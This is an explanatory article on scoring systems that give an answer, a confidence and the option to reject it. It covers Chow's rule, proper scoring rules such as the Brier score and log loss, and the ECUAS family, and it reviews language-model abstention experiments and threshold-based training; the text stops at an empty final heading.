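# Scoring a system's answers, confidences and rejections with one proper scoring rule

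## What is scored: an answer, a confidence and the option to reject

Many automated systems, such as machines that read printed digits and language models that answer questions, return an answer together with a probability that it is right. A person or another program can then use the probability to decide whether to use the answer or do without it. Scoring such a system means evaluating the answer and the probability together. Most of the usual measures cover only one of them, and a system can be good at one and poor at the other.

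An editor writing a caption asks a system what year the Suez Canal opened. The system answers 1869 and gives a probability of 0.8 that this is correct. The editor can print the date, or reject the answer and look the date up. Looking it up takes ten minutes, while printing a wrong date means putting a correction slip in every copy. Whether 0.8 is high enough depends on how much worse the correction slips would be than the ten minutes of work, and the system usually has no information about either.

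### The terms

The answer is the output the system chooses, such as a class label, a digit or a date. In free text, "1869" and "it opened in 1869" are the same answer because they have the same meaning. The answer's probability has to cover every phrasing with that meaning, so the probability of one exact string is generally too low to use as the confidence.

*Confidence*, written c, is the system's stated probability that its answer is correct. The stated probability of error is 1 − c, which is 0.2 in the canal example.

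*Rejection* is the decision not to use the answer. The user can make it, as the editor does, or the system can make it by declining to answer. In the character-reading machines that the engineer C. K. Chow analysed in 1970 (reprinted in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977), a rejected character went to a second scan or to a person. Chow pointed out that the number of errors avoided seldom equals the number of characters rejected, because the machine also rejects some characters it would have read correctly.

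The *rejection cost*, γ, is the cost of rejecting an answer, on a scale where using a wrong answer costs 1 and using a right one costs 0. Chow's formula converts any three such costs to this scale, provided a wrong answer costs more than a right one. It subtracts the cost of a right answer from the cost of a rejection, then divides by the difference in cost between a wrong answer and a right one. If the correction slips cost 200 dollars, the editor's ten minutes cost 20 dollars and a right date costs nothing, γ is 20/200, or 0.1.

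The loss for a rejection appears in current work on language models under other names. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a model a short factual question and a threshold, and the model must either answer briefly or reply "IDK". At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85 and abstaining earns nothing. Measured as losses from the best result, these scores become 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and 0.15 for a rejection, which is 1 minus the threshold.

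The *error rate*, e, is the share of all answers that are wrong, including those the user rejects. Chow's error rate counts only the wrong answers that aren't rejected. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the user rejects 15 answers, of which 10 were wrong. Chow's error rate is then 10 percent, while e is still 20 percent.

*Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches the frequency of correct answers at that confidence. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right. *Discrimination* is how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever numerical values the confidences take.

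Forecasts can discriminate between rain and no rain and still be poorly calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 rain forecasts by the probability the forecaster had stated. Rain followed 7 percent of the forecasts below 0.2, and the frequency rose steadily from group to group, so the forecasts did discriminate. But their calibration was poor, because it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 0.8 or more. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale, which requires no new knowledge of the weather.

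The opposite fault is harder to repair. A forecaster in a place where it rains on 30 percent of days can forecast a 0.3 chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone choose which days to carry an umbrella.

### Proper scoring rules

A score for stated probabilities should not reward people for stating probabilities they don't believe. Brier complained that forecasters could gain under the verification schemes of his day by "hedging" or "playing the system", and that working out which forecast would score well was often easier than analysing the weather.

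The modern name for a score free of this fault is a *proper scoring rule*: a score whose expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. It is *strictly* proper if no other statement does as well. Put formally, let an event have true probability p, and let S(c, 1) and S(c, 0) be the scores for stating c when the event happens and when it does not. With lower scores better, the rule is proper if the expected score

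p · S(c, 1) + (1 − p) · S(c, 0)

is at its minimum at c = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice. For a yes/no event the *Brier score* is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome: (1 − c)² if the event happens and c² if it does not. The *log loss* is −ln c if the event happens and −ln(1 − c) if it does not. (Brier's own formula adds up the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figure used here.)

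Suppose the true probability is 0.7. A system that states 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it states 0.9, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. The expected log loss is also worse for 0.9, at 0.765 against 0.611. The table adds two more stated probabilities and, for contrast, a score that is not proper, the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

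| Stated probability (true probability 0.7) | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | Expected absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.300 | infinite | 0.30 |

The last column keeps falling as the stated probability rises, so a system trained or ranked on absolute distance would do best to claim certainty whenever it thought an answer more likely right than wrong. Absolute distance resembles the Brier score, but under it the stated confidence would no longer show how likely the system thought its answer was to be right.

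If an event has probability p and the system states confidence c, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is, and the second is a penalty for misstatement that vanishes only at c = p. The penalty is symmetric, so when p = 0.7, stating 0.5 or 0.9 adds 0.04 to the expected score. Expected log loss is also lowest at c = p, but its penalty is asymmetric. In the same example, overstating by 0.2 adds 0.154 and understating by 0.2 adds 0.082. A claim of certainty that turns out wrong receives an infinite log loss.

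Properness concerns the average score. When an event with a 70 percent chance happens, a system that stated 0.9 gets a better Brier score than one that stated 0.7 (0.01 against 0.09, where lower is better). But its average is worse over a long run, because it scores much worse in the 30 percent of cases where the event doesn't happen (0.81 against 0.49).

### Why two numbers may not settle a choice

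Either rule can score a system that answers questions if the event is "this answer is right" and the stated probability is c. The obvious way to use this confidence-only score is to report it next to the error rate. If one system is better on both measures, there may be little doubt about which to prefer, but often neither system is better on both.

Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions. System A gets 10 wrong and states a confidence of 0.9 every time. System B gets 14 wrong, but its confidences help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. It states 0.975 for 80 answers, of which 2 are wrong, and 0.4 for the other 20, of which 12 are wrong. Both systems are perfectly calibrated. B has the better Brier score on its confidences, 0.068 against 0.090, despite its higher error rate.

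The choice between A and B depends on γ, the loss from each rejection. Suppose the user accepts all of A's answers, which all carry the same confidence, and rejects B's 20 doubtful ones. Each error adds a loss of 1, so A's 10 errors give a loss of 10. If γ is 0.1, B is better, with a loss of 2 from errors in its accepted answers and 20 × 0.1 = 2 from rejections, or 4 in total. If γ is 0.5, the rejections alone add 10, so B's loss is 12 and A is better, although the error rates and Brier scores are unchanged.

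The conflict also turns up in real measurements. Estienne and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 455 trivia questions and marked the answers by hand. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote out its confidence as a number, 10.8 percent of its answers were wrong and the Brier score of the confidences was 0.080. When the researchers took the confidence from the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, the error rate was 11.9 percent and the Brier score 0.063. One method gave slightly better answers and the other gave better confidences. (The two Brier scores are not even strictly comparable, since each depends on which of its own answers were right.)

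Some researchers prefer to report the numbers separately. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) proposes reporting a utility score that credits abstention, the abstention rate, and a Brier or log score on the answers the model gave. The utility score assumes calibrated confidences, so the proper score is used to check that assumption and is not added to the utility. Separate numbers are useful for diagnosis, because a bad total doesn't show whether the answers or the confidences are at fault. They are less useful to someone who has to pick one system, or to a developer who needs a single quantity to improve. Both still have to weight the numbers somehow, and it is hard to see what could justify the weights other than the harm that errors and rejections cause.

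A single score that reflects what a user gains or loses must penalize wrong answers and reward confidences that help the user decide which answers to reject. It must also be proper, so that a system cannot improve its score by misstating its confidence.

### Origins

The probability score and the option to reject came from separate fields. Brier worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, where forecasters tried his score on experimental six-hour rain forecasts. His score covers probabilities but has no option to reject. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) included that option. Chow was designing machines to read characters on business documents such as cheques, and he assigned a cost to each possible decision, with a higher cost for a misreading than for a rejection, and a higher cost for a rejection than for a correct reading. In the text that Agrawala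 reprinted, Chow also allowed different misreadings to have different costs, since mistaking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than mistaking it for a nine. His 1970 paper reduced the simplest case, with one cost for all errors and one for all rejections, to the single normalised cost called γ here.

Research on educational testing came closest to the present problem. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, looked for scoring rules under which a student maximises the expected score only by stating honest degrees of belief. For items with two possible answers, they gave a method for generating practically unlimited numbers of such rules. They then showed that the same rules need only a minor modification when the student must also supply the answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement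 Learning for Confidence Calibration*, restate that modification for language models. The system offers several answers with a confidence for each, and earns a constant bonus if the correct one is among them. Their own work concerns a single answer and lets the bonus vary with the confidence. They call Shuford and colleagues' paper the most relevant earlier work and describe proper scores that also reward accuracy as relatively underexplored.

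In May 2026 Estienne and colleagues proposed a family of scores called ECUAS, for "expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems". It starts from Chow's costs, where a user accepts or rejects each answer according to the stated confidence and incurs the resulting cost. Because the rejection cost differs between users, the score adds up the costs users would incur over the whole range of rejection costs. A parameter n controls the weight on each rejection cost.

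## Scoring when the cost of rejecting is known

If a user knows the rejection cost γ, the costs alone determine the score, which is 0 for using a right answer, 1 for using a wrong one and γ for rejecting.

### Chow's rule

Suppose an answer comes with confidence c and the user takes that number at face value. Accepting the answer costs 1 with probability 1 − c and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 1 − c. Rejecting costs γ whether the answer was right or wrong. Chow's rule is to take the cheaper option and accept the answer when

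1 − c ≤ γ.

If the confidence is accurate, the expected cost is then the smaller of the error probability and γ, written min(1 − c, γ).

In the canal example, c is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, so the editor should look the date up, which costs 20 dollars of working time against an expected 40 dollars for correction slips. The editor should print the date without checking only if the confidence is at least 0.9. When the error probability equals γ, the two options have the same expected cost and the user can choose either, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*.

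The system should first choose the most probable answer, because it has the lowest expected cost if the user accepts it. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, stress that the user can then decide from the answer and its confidence, without seeing the probabilities of the other answers. If some errors cost more than others, the system should instead choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, and the user should compare that expected cost with γ.

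With K possible answers, the most probable one has a probability of at least 1/K, so its error probability is at most 1 − 1/K. A user with γ at or above this limit should accept everything. The limit is 0.5 for a yes/no question, but for free-text answers there is no limit below 1.

### Why the score is proper

The *fixed-cost score* of an output is the loss from applying Chow's rule to it. The score is γ if 1 − c is greater than γ. Otherwise, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

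To see that this score is proper, let p be the true probability that the system's most probable answer is right. The user either rejects the system's answer, at a cost of γ, or accepts it, at an expected cost of at least 1 − p, so no output can have an expected score below min(1 − p, γ). A system that gives its most probable answer and states c = p achieves this minimum, so it cannot do better by changing its answer or misstating its confidence.

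The same argument works for any set of costs. Let d(q) be the decision with the lowest expected cost under stated probabilities q. If the true probabilities are p, then d(p) has the lowest expected cost of all decisions, including d(q). So the cost of d(q) is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose γ is 0.2 and the true probability p is 0.7. If the system states 0.7 or 0.75, the user rejects the answer and the score is 0.2. If it states 0.9, the user accepts the answer and the expected score worsens to 0.3. In general, a misstatement worsens the expected score only if it changes the user's decision, and then by the distance between 1 − p and γ.

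### Coverage and selective risk

Over a whole test set, the average cost depends on two quantities. *Coverage* is the share of answers that the user accepts. *Selective risk* is the average cost of the accepted answers, which here is simply the share of them that are wrong. The average cost is

selective risk × coverage + γ × (1 − coverage).

A system that declines to answer some questions can be scored in the same way even if it states no confidence, because the formula uses only its decisions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The prompts did not mention how the answers would be graded. The average costs below are calculated from the paper's counts.

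| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Coverage | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| Selective risk | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Average cost at γ = 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Average cost at γ = 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Average cost at γ = 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

Ranking the models by the share of questions they get right is the same as setting γ to 1, which makes declining as bad as being wrong. o4-mini is slightly better by that measure, but GPT-5-mini has the lower average cost at any γ below about 0.92. Few users would consider an "I don't know" almost as bad as a false answer.

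A useful baseline is to reject every question, which gives an average loss of γ. By the formula, a system beats this baseline only if its selective risk is below γ. GPT-5-mini beats it only when γ is above 0.565, so when γ is 0.25, a user would do better to ignore both models.

Coverage and selective risk can also be used when γ is hard to state, for instance because errors harm patients' health and rejections take up doctors' time. A user can set a ceiling on selective risk and ask for the greatest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems, like Chow's, are solved by choosing the best answer and accepting it if its expected cost is below a threshold, but here the threshold depends on the whole mix of easy and hard questions. Ties at the threshold may have to be broken at random. If a clinic must accept half of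 all answers, and 40 percent have an error probability of 0.05 and another 20 percent have one of 0.1, it should accept all the answers at 0.05 and a random half of those at 0.1.

### Exam marks on the same scale

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess because most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". They propose stating a threshold t in the question and giving 1 for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Each mark is 1 minus the cost, where the cost of rejecting is γ = 1 − t. In their equivalent version with a penalty, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t).

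At t = 0.75, γ is 0.25 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 0.8 chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. With a 0.7 chance, it earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should say it doesn't know. On the cost scale, the expected cost of answering is 0.2 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, and the cost of declining is 0.25, so the decisions are the same. The table also lists the marks from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, which are γ minus the cost.

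| Scheme at t = 0.75 | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Reward for declining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| γ minus cost | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

The choice of scheme doesn't affect which system scores better at a single threshold, but it does matter for an average over several thresholds. The penalty version divides every cost by γ, so an error loses 9 points at t = 0.9 and 1 point at t = 0.5, and the strictest threshold can dominate the average.

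### Whether models follow a stated threshold

When the prompt states t, the model has to estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with t to decide whether to answer or reject. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that language models often fail at this.

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 written into the questions. They report that the models declined more often as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. But the models still answered too often at 0.75 and 0.9, where all four had negative average scores under the penalty scheme and would have done better by declining every question.

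Scores improved when the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. At t = 0.5, this check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. The same check lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71 to 61 percent. Accuracy ignores the threshold and counts only right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the check.

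However, declining more often is weak evidence that a model is using the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 1,000 short questions. At t = 0.75, the models declined 20 percent of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models decline more often, but the rate barely changed with that line (−0.8 percentage points) and fell by 5.5 points without it.

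Moon also looked for contradictory decisions. A model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a higher one, unless the threshold itself changes the model's estimate of being right. On average, models made contradictory decisions on 13.5 percent of questions, and one model version did so on 40 percent.

Poor self-knowledge doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon showed the models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer. On a measure where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037, though this is harder to interpret because some of them gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46, yet raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed its decisions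 about its own answers by only 3.4 points. These models are all small by current standards, and the larger commercial models in Kalai and colleagues' test did respond to the threshold, though not enough.

The alternative is to get a confidence from the model and apply Chow's rule outside it. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, took the probability it gave to "yes", and corrected that probability using answers already marked right or wrong. When the threshold t was applied to the corrected probabilities, the models answered 46 percent of questions at t = 0.5, 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9. At t = 0.5, where rejecting everything costs 0.5, the average cost was 0.408, against 0.475 when the models decided for themselves using the "I abstain" line. At t = 0.75, the two methods showed no clear difference in average cost.

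*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares similar methods on Qwen3-14B, using 2,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA and thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. One method was an outside filter like Moon's. Another was a selector, a separate copy of the model trained on 8,000 marked answers to predict which answers were right. The costs below are averages over the two thresholds.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Average cost |
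|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 0.391 |
| Outside filter on the model's own confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.226 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.208 |
| Reject everything | 0% | – | 0.250 |

The selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors on them, so its advantage came from better discrimination, not just more caution. But neither method carried over well to another set of questions, NQ-Open, where the selector's average cost was 0.262 and the filter's was 0.281, both worse than rejecting everything. Moon found a similar problem. Confidences corrected on TriviaQA were too high for questions about more obscure subjects, and at t = 0.75 the outside threshold again did worse than rejecting everything. Applying Chow's rule outside the model guarantees that the threshold has an effect, but the quality of the decisions still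 depends on the quality of the confidences.

### Training a model to use the threshold

Researchers have also tried to train models to make the decision themselves, by varying the threshold during reinforcement learning and rewarding the model with the marks for each threshold. An early attempt by Wu and colleagues produced a model that behaved much the same at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a step in the standard training algorithm. For each question, the algorithm samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

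Suppose a group contains six right answers, two wrong ones and no "I don't know". At t = 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and at t = 0.9 they are 1 and −9. After subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both cases give 0.58 for a right answer and −1.73 for a wrong one. The larger penalty has no effect, so the group doesn't train the model to behave differently at the two thresholds. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes, which He and colleagues found were rare.

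To remedy this, they stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled the rewards down to 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining. These final rewards equal γ minus the cost, so by the end they were training the model directly on the fixed-cost score.

The training partly worked. As t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that a model with 4 billion parameters declined rose from about 19 to 49 percent, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. That is well short of 90 percent, and even an accuracy of exactly 90 percent would not prove that the model was following Chow's rule. A model could average 90 percent by giving 80 answers that were certain to be right and 20 that had an even chance, but the rule would reject those 20.

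Results also varied widely by subject. The model always met the requested accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, it fell short by an average of 38 percentage points, almost as much as a model trained only to give right answers, which fell short by 39.

Other training experiments were less successful. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, making the reward depend on the requested threshold brought no reliable gain over a fixed reward, even though the training did not divide by the standard deviation. The amount of training may explain the difference, since each of those runs used only 504 questions and He and colleagues used 30,000. Moon trained a model at four thresholds and found that it answered less as the threshold rose. But when a single instruction to keep replies short was added, the model went back to answering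 93 percent of questions at t = 0.75.

For evaluation, it seems safer to collect a confidence with each answer and apply the rejection threshold afterwards. If the model itself chooses whether to answer or reject and scores badly, we can't tell from the score whether it misjudged its chance of being correct or applied the threshold incorrectly.

### The limit of a single rejection cost

The fixed-cost score is proper but not strictly proper. At γ = 0.2, the user accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 0.8, so confidences of 0.81 and 0.99 get the same score, which is 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. A system could state 0.81 for every answer it expects the user to accept and 0.5 for the rest, and it would score as well as a system with perfectly accurate confidences.

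The difference matters to a user with another rejection cost. Suppose the answers are right 81 percent of the time and the user's γ is 0.05. If the system states a confidence of 0.81, this user rejects the answers at a cost of 0.05 each. If it states 0.99, the user accepts them at an average cost of 0.19. The score at γ = 0.2 is the same in both cases.

Which system does better can also depend on γ. For systems A and B from earlier, B has the lower cost when γ is between 0.025 and 0.4, and A does when γ is above 0.4. A benchmark that reports results at one threshold shows the comparison at only one value of γ.

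*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (Burns, 2025) raises a related objection, that penalty schemes treat all responses on the same side of the threshold alike. It proposes a score that uses all the probabilities a model assigns. The score is the probability on the right answer minus the probability on wrong ones, shrunk according to the probability on "I don't know". The objection is sound, and this score does distinguish 0.81 from 0.99, but a remedy must also be proper, and this one is not. If two possible answers have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, reporting those probabilities scores 0.16 on average, while putting all the probability on the likelier answer scores 0.4.

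A single γ is still the right choice when there is one use with known costs. A bank that sends rejected cheques to a clerk knows roughly what the clerk's time costs and what a misread cheque costs. If it accepts readings with confidences of 0.81 and 0.99 alike, the difference doesn't matter to it, and a more sensitive score might lead it to buy a machine that is better at distinctions the bank never acts on. Costs can also vary between items. If misreading a large cheque does more harm, the bank can apply a lower γ to large cheques and weight their scores by the harm an error would do, and the total remains proper because each cheque's score is proper.

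When users' rejection costs differ, averaging the fixed-cost score over a range of them keeps it proper, and can make it strictly proper too.

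## Averaging over rejection costs: the Brier and cross-entropy versions

Suppose three users share one system, and their rejection costs are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. The system gives an answer with confidence 0.9, so its stated probability of error is 0.1. This exceeds the first user's rejection cost, so that user rejects the answer, while the other two accept it. If the answer is right, the three users' losses are 0.05, 0 and 0, which average 0.017. If it is wrong, their losses are 0.05, 1 and 1, which average 0.683. If the system had stated a confidence of 0.99, all three would have accepted, and the average loss would be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

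So this average separates 0.9 from 0.99, which the score at γ = 0.2 alone does not. But it still treats 0.81 and 0.94 alike, because each of the three users makes the same decision at both confidences. Separating every pair of confidences requires a continuous range of users, so that some user's rejection cost always lies between the two stated error probabilities.

### From a sum to an integral

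Let w(γ) be the weight on users with rejection cost γ. It can be zero but never negative. The combined score of one answer is the fixed-cost score multiplied by this weight and added up over the rejection costs:

∫ w(γ) × (fixed-cost score at γ) dγ, from γ = 0 to M.

The upper limit M is 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of possible answers, because users with rejection costs above this limit accept every answer. For free-text answers, M is 1.

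The stated error probability, 1 − c, cuts the range in two. Users with γ below it reject the answer and pay γ, while the rest accept it and pay 0 or 1. A right answer therefore scores

R = ∫ γ w(γ) dγ, from 0 to 1 − c,

and a wrong answer scores R + A, where

A = ∫ w(γ) dγ, from 1 − c to M.

R is the cost of the rejections, which applies whether or not the answer was right. A is the total weight of the users who accepted. Raising c lowers R and raises A, which on balance improves the score of a right answer and worsens the score of a wrong one.

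The integral stays proper because each fixed-cost score is proper. At every γ, no output has a lower expected cost than the most probable answer with its true probability, p, as the confidence. Multiplying this inequality by a nonnegative weight and integrating over γ preserves it. Estienne and colleagues prove the result this way, assuming the integrals are finite. A negative weight would break the proof because the score would then reward bad decisions at some rejection costs.

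The integral can also be strictly proper, unlike the score at a single γ. A misstated confidence changes the decisions only of users whose γ lies between 1 − p and 1 − c, and each of them loses the distance between γ and 1 − p. The misstatement therefore adds

∫ |γ − (1 − p)| w(γ) dγ, taken between 1 − p and 1 − c,

to the expected score. If the weight is positive throughout the range, this is above zero for every misstatement. With a constant weight of 2 it equals (c − p)², which is the Brier score's penalty. In the earlier example of answers that are right 81 percent of the time, stating 0.99 would now add 0.18², or 0.032, to the expected score.

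The idea of building a score from many decisions goes back to Shuford and colleagues, and Schervish generalised it in 1989. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) presents the general theorem that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for yes/no events is a weighted sum of elementary scores, each of which is the cost of deciding at one threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) adds that the score is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere. So anyone who picks a proper score for a yes/no event also picks a weight over costs, even if they don't mean to.

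### The ECUAS weight

Estienne and colleagues use the weight

w(γ) = α γ^(n−1), with α = (n + 1)/M^(n+1) and n ≥ 0.

A larger n puts more weight on high rejection costs. The factor α only sets the scale, so that the score is 1 when the confidence is 1/K, the lowest confidence the most probable answer can have.

Working out the two integrals for n above 0 gives

- right: ((1 − c)/M)^(n+1)
- wrong: the same, plus (n + 1)/(n M^(n+1)) × (M^n − (1 − c)^n).

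At n = 0 the weight is 1/(Mγ), and the integral of 1/γ is a logarithm:

- right: (1 − c)/M
- wrong: the same, plus (1/M) × ln(M/(1 − c)).

ECUAS_n is the mean of these scores over the test set. A system can state a confidence below 1/K, even though the most probable answer must have a probability of at least 1/K. The researchers' code gives such an answer a score of 1 and prints a warning.

For free text, where K is unlimited and M is 1, the formulas become short.

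| Confidence | n = 1, right | n = 1, wrong | n = 0, right | n = 0, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | (1 − c)² | 1 + c² | 1 − c | 1 − c − ln(1 − c) |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.193 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 2.403 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1.9801 | 0.01 | 4.615 |

For example, the wrong answer at confidence 0.9 has a total cost of 1.81 at n = 1, where the weight is 2 everywhere. Users with γ below 0.1 reject the answer, and their rejection costs add up to 0.1² = 0.01. Users with γ above 0.1 accept it and incur the full cost of the error, which adds 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

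No answer can score worse than 2 at n = 1, but scores at n = 0 have no upper limit. At n = 0, each tenfold cut in the stated error probability adds about 2.3 to the score of a wrong answer (ln 10, minus a small reduction in rejection costs), and a wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 scores infinity, as it does under log loss.

The two versions can rank systems differently. Of the two earlier systems, A makes fewer errors and is slightly better at n = 1 (0.190 against 0.208), while B has more informative confidences and is better at n = 0 (0.275 against 0.330).

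Both versions also appear when an examiner averages marks over thresholds. With Kalai and colleagues' reward for declining, an even average over all t from 0 to 1 gives 1 minus half the n = 1 score. With their penalty for errors, where each mark is 1 minus the cost divided by γ, the same average gives 1 minus the n = 0 score. Moon notes that the penalty mark at a single threshold is, up to scaling and a term that depends only on correctness, one of the elementary scores that proper scoring rules combine.

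### At n = 1 the score is the error rate plus the Brier score

With unlimited K, a right answer scores (1 − c)² at n = 1, which is the Brier score of its confidence. A wrong answer scores 1 + c², where c² is again the Brier score of the confidence and the 1 is a charge for being wrong. Averaged over a test set, this gives

ECUAS_1 = e + Brier score of the confidences.

This is algebra, so it holds for any set of answers, well calibrated or not. The sum of the two numbers that researchers often report side by side is twice the cost to users whose rejection costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

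The TriviaQA results of Estienne and colleagues can be used to check that the score is the sum of the error rate and the Brier score, since they list all three. For Qwen3.5 9B, with the confidence taken from the probability of the answer's words, the error rate is 0.251 and the Brier score is 0.132. Their sum is 0.383, and the reported score is 0.382. The researchers paired each of seven models with three ways of getting a confidence, and in all 21 cases the sum is within 0.001 of the reported score, a difference that rounding explains.

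The sum also allows a single comparison between two ways of getting a confidence from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose earlier results conflicted. It is 0.188 for written-out confidences and 0.182 for word probabilities, so the better confidences slightly outweigh the extra errors. However, a gap of 0.006 on 455 questions is too small to support a strong conclusion.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same sum, with the sign reversed, as a training reward.

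### With two classes only the Brier score remains

A fixed number of classes changes the balance between the two parts. Take a constant weight of 2 and stop the integral at M = 1 − 1/K. A right answer still scores (1 − c)². A wrong one scores (1 − c)² + 2(M − 1 + c), which simplifies to c² + 1 − 2/K. Dividing by M², as the ECUAS scale requires, gives the general formula

ECUAS_1 = (Brier score of the confidences + (1 − 2/K) × e) / (1 − 1/K)².

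With ten classes, each error adds a penalty of 0.8 to its Brier score, and the total is divided by 0.81. With a hundred classes the penalty is 0.98, so the result is close to the result for an unlimited number of classes. With two classes the penalty is zero and the divisor is 1/4, so ECUAS_1 is four times the ordinary Brier score.

Errors carry no separate charge here because the integral leaves out users with γ between 1/2 and 1. In free text these users reject the least certain answers, but with only two possible answers they accept everything. They would incur a loss of 1 for every error whatever the confidence, so with a weight of 2 over a range of length 1/2, including them would add exactly 1 per error. The score still penalizes errors without them. The chosen answer always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so its Brier score is at most 0.25 if it is right and at least 0.25 if it is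 wrong.

Estienne and colleagues also tested classifiers, dividing each score by that of a naive system that always outputs the overall class frequencies. This division removes the factor of 4, so the Brier score and ECUAS_1 should agree exactly on two-class data. They agree to four decimals in all eight results on text sentiment and speaker verification. For instance, GPT-2, shown four examples and then recalibrated, scores 0.3368 on both measures for sentiment.

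Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, prove the two-class link in another form. A system states a probability x for an event whose true probability is q. A user with rejection cost γ acts on "yes" if x is at least 1 − γ, acts on "no" if x is at most γ, and otherwise defers, which is the same as rejecting. If ℓ(γ) is the user's expected loss, then

2 ∫ ℓ(γ) dγ, from 0 to 1/2, = (x − q)² + q(1 − q).

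The right-hand side is the expected Brier score, and the left-hand side is the average loss when γ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/2. The proof splits each choice between yes, no and deferring into two simpler decisions, with thresholds at γ and 1 − γ. As γ runs from 0 to 1/2, the two thresholds together cover the range from 0 to 1. This connects rejection to an older result about decisions with two options, such as whether to treat a patient. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally in such decisions.

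### A better average can hide a worse decision

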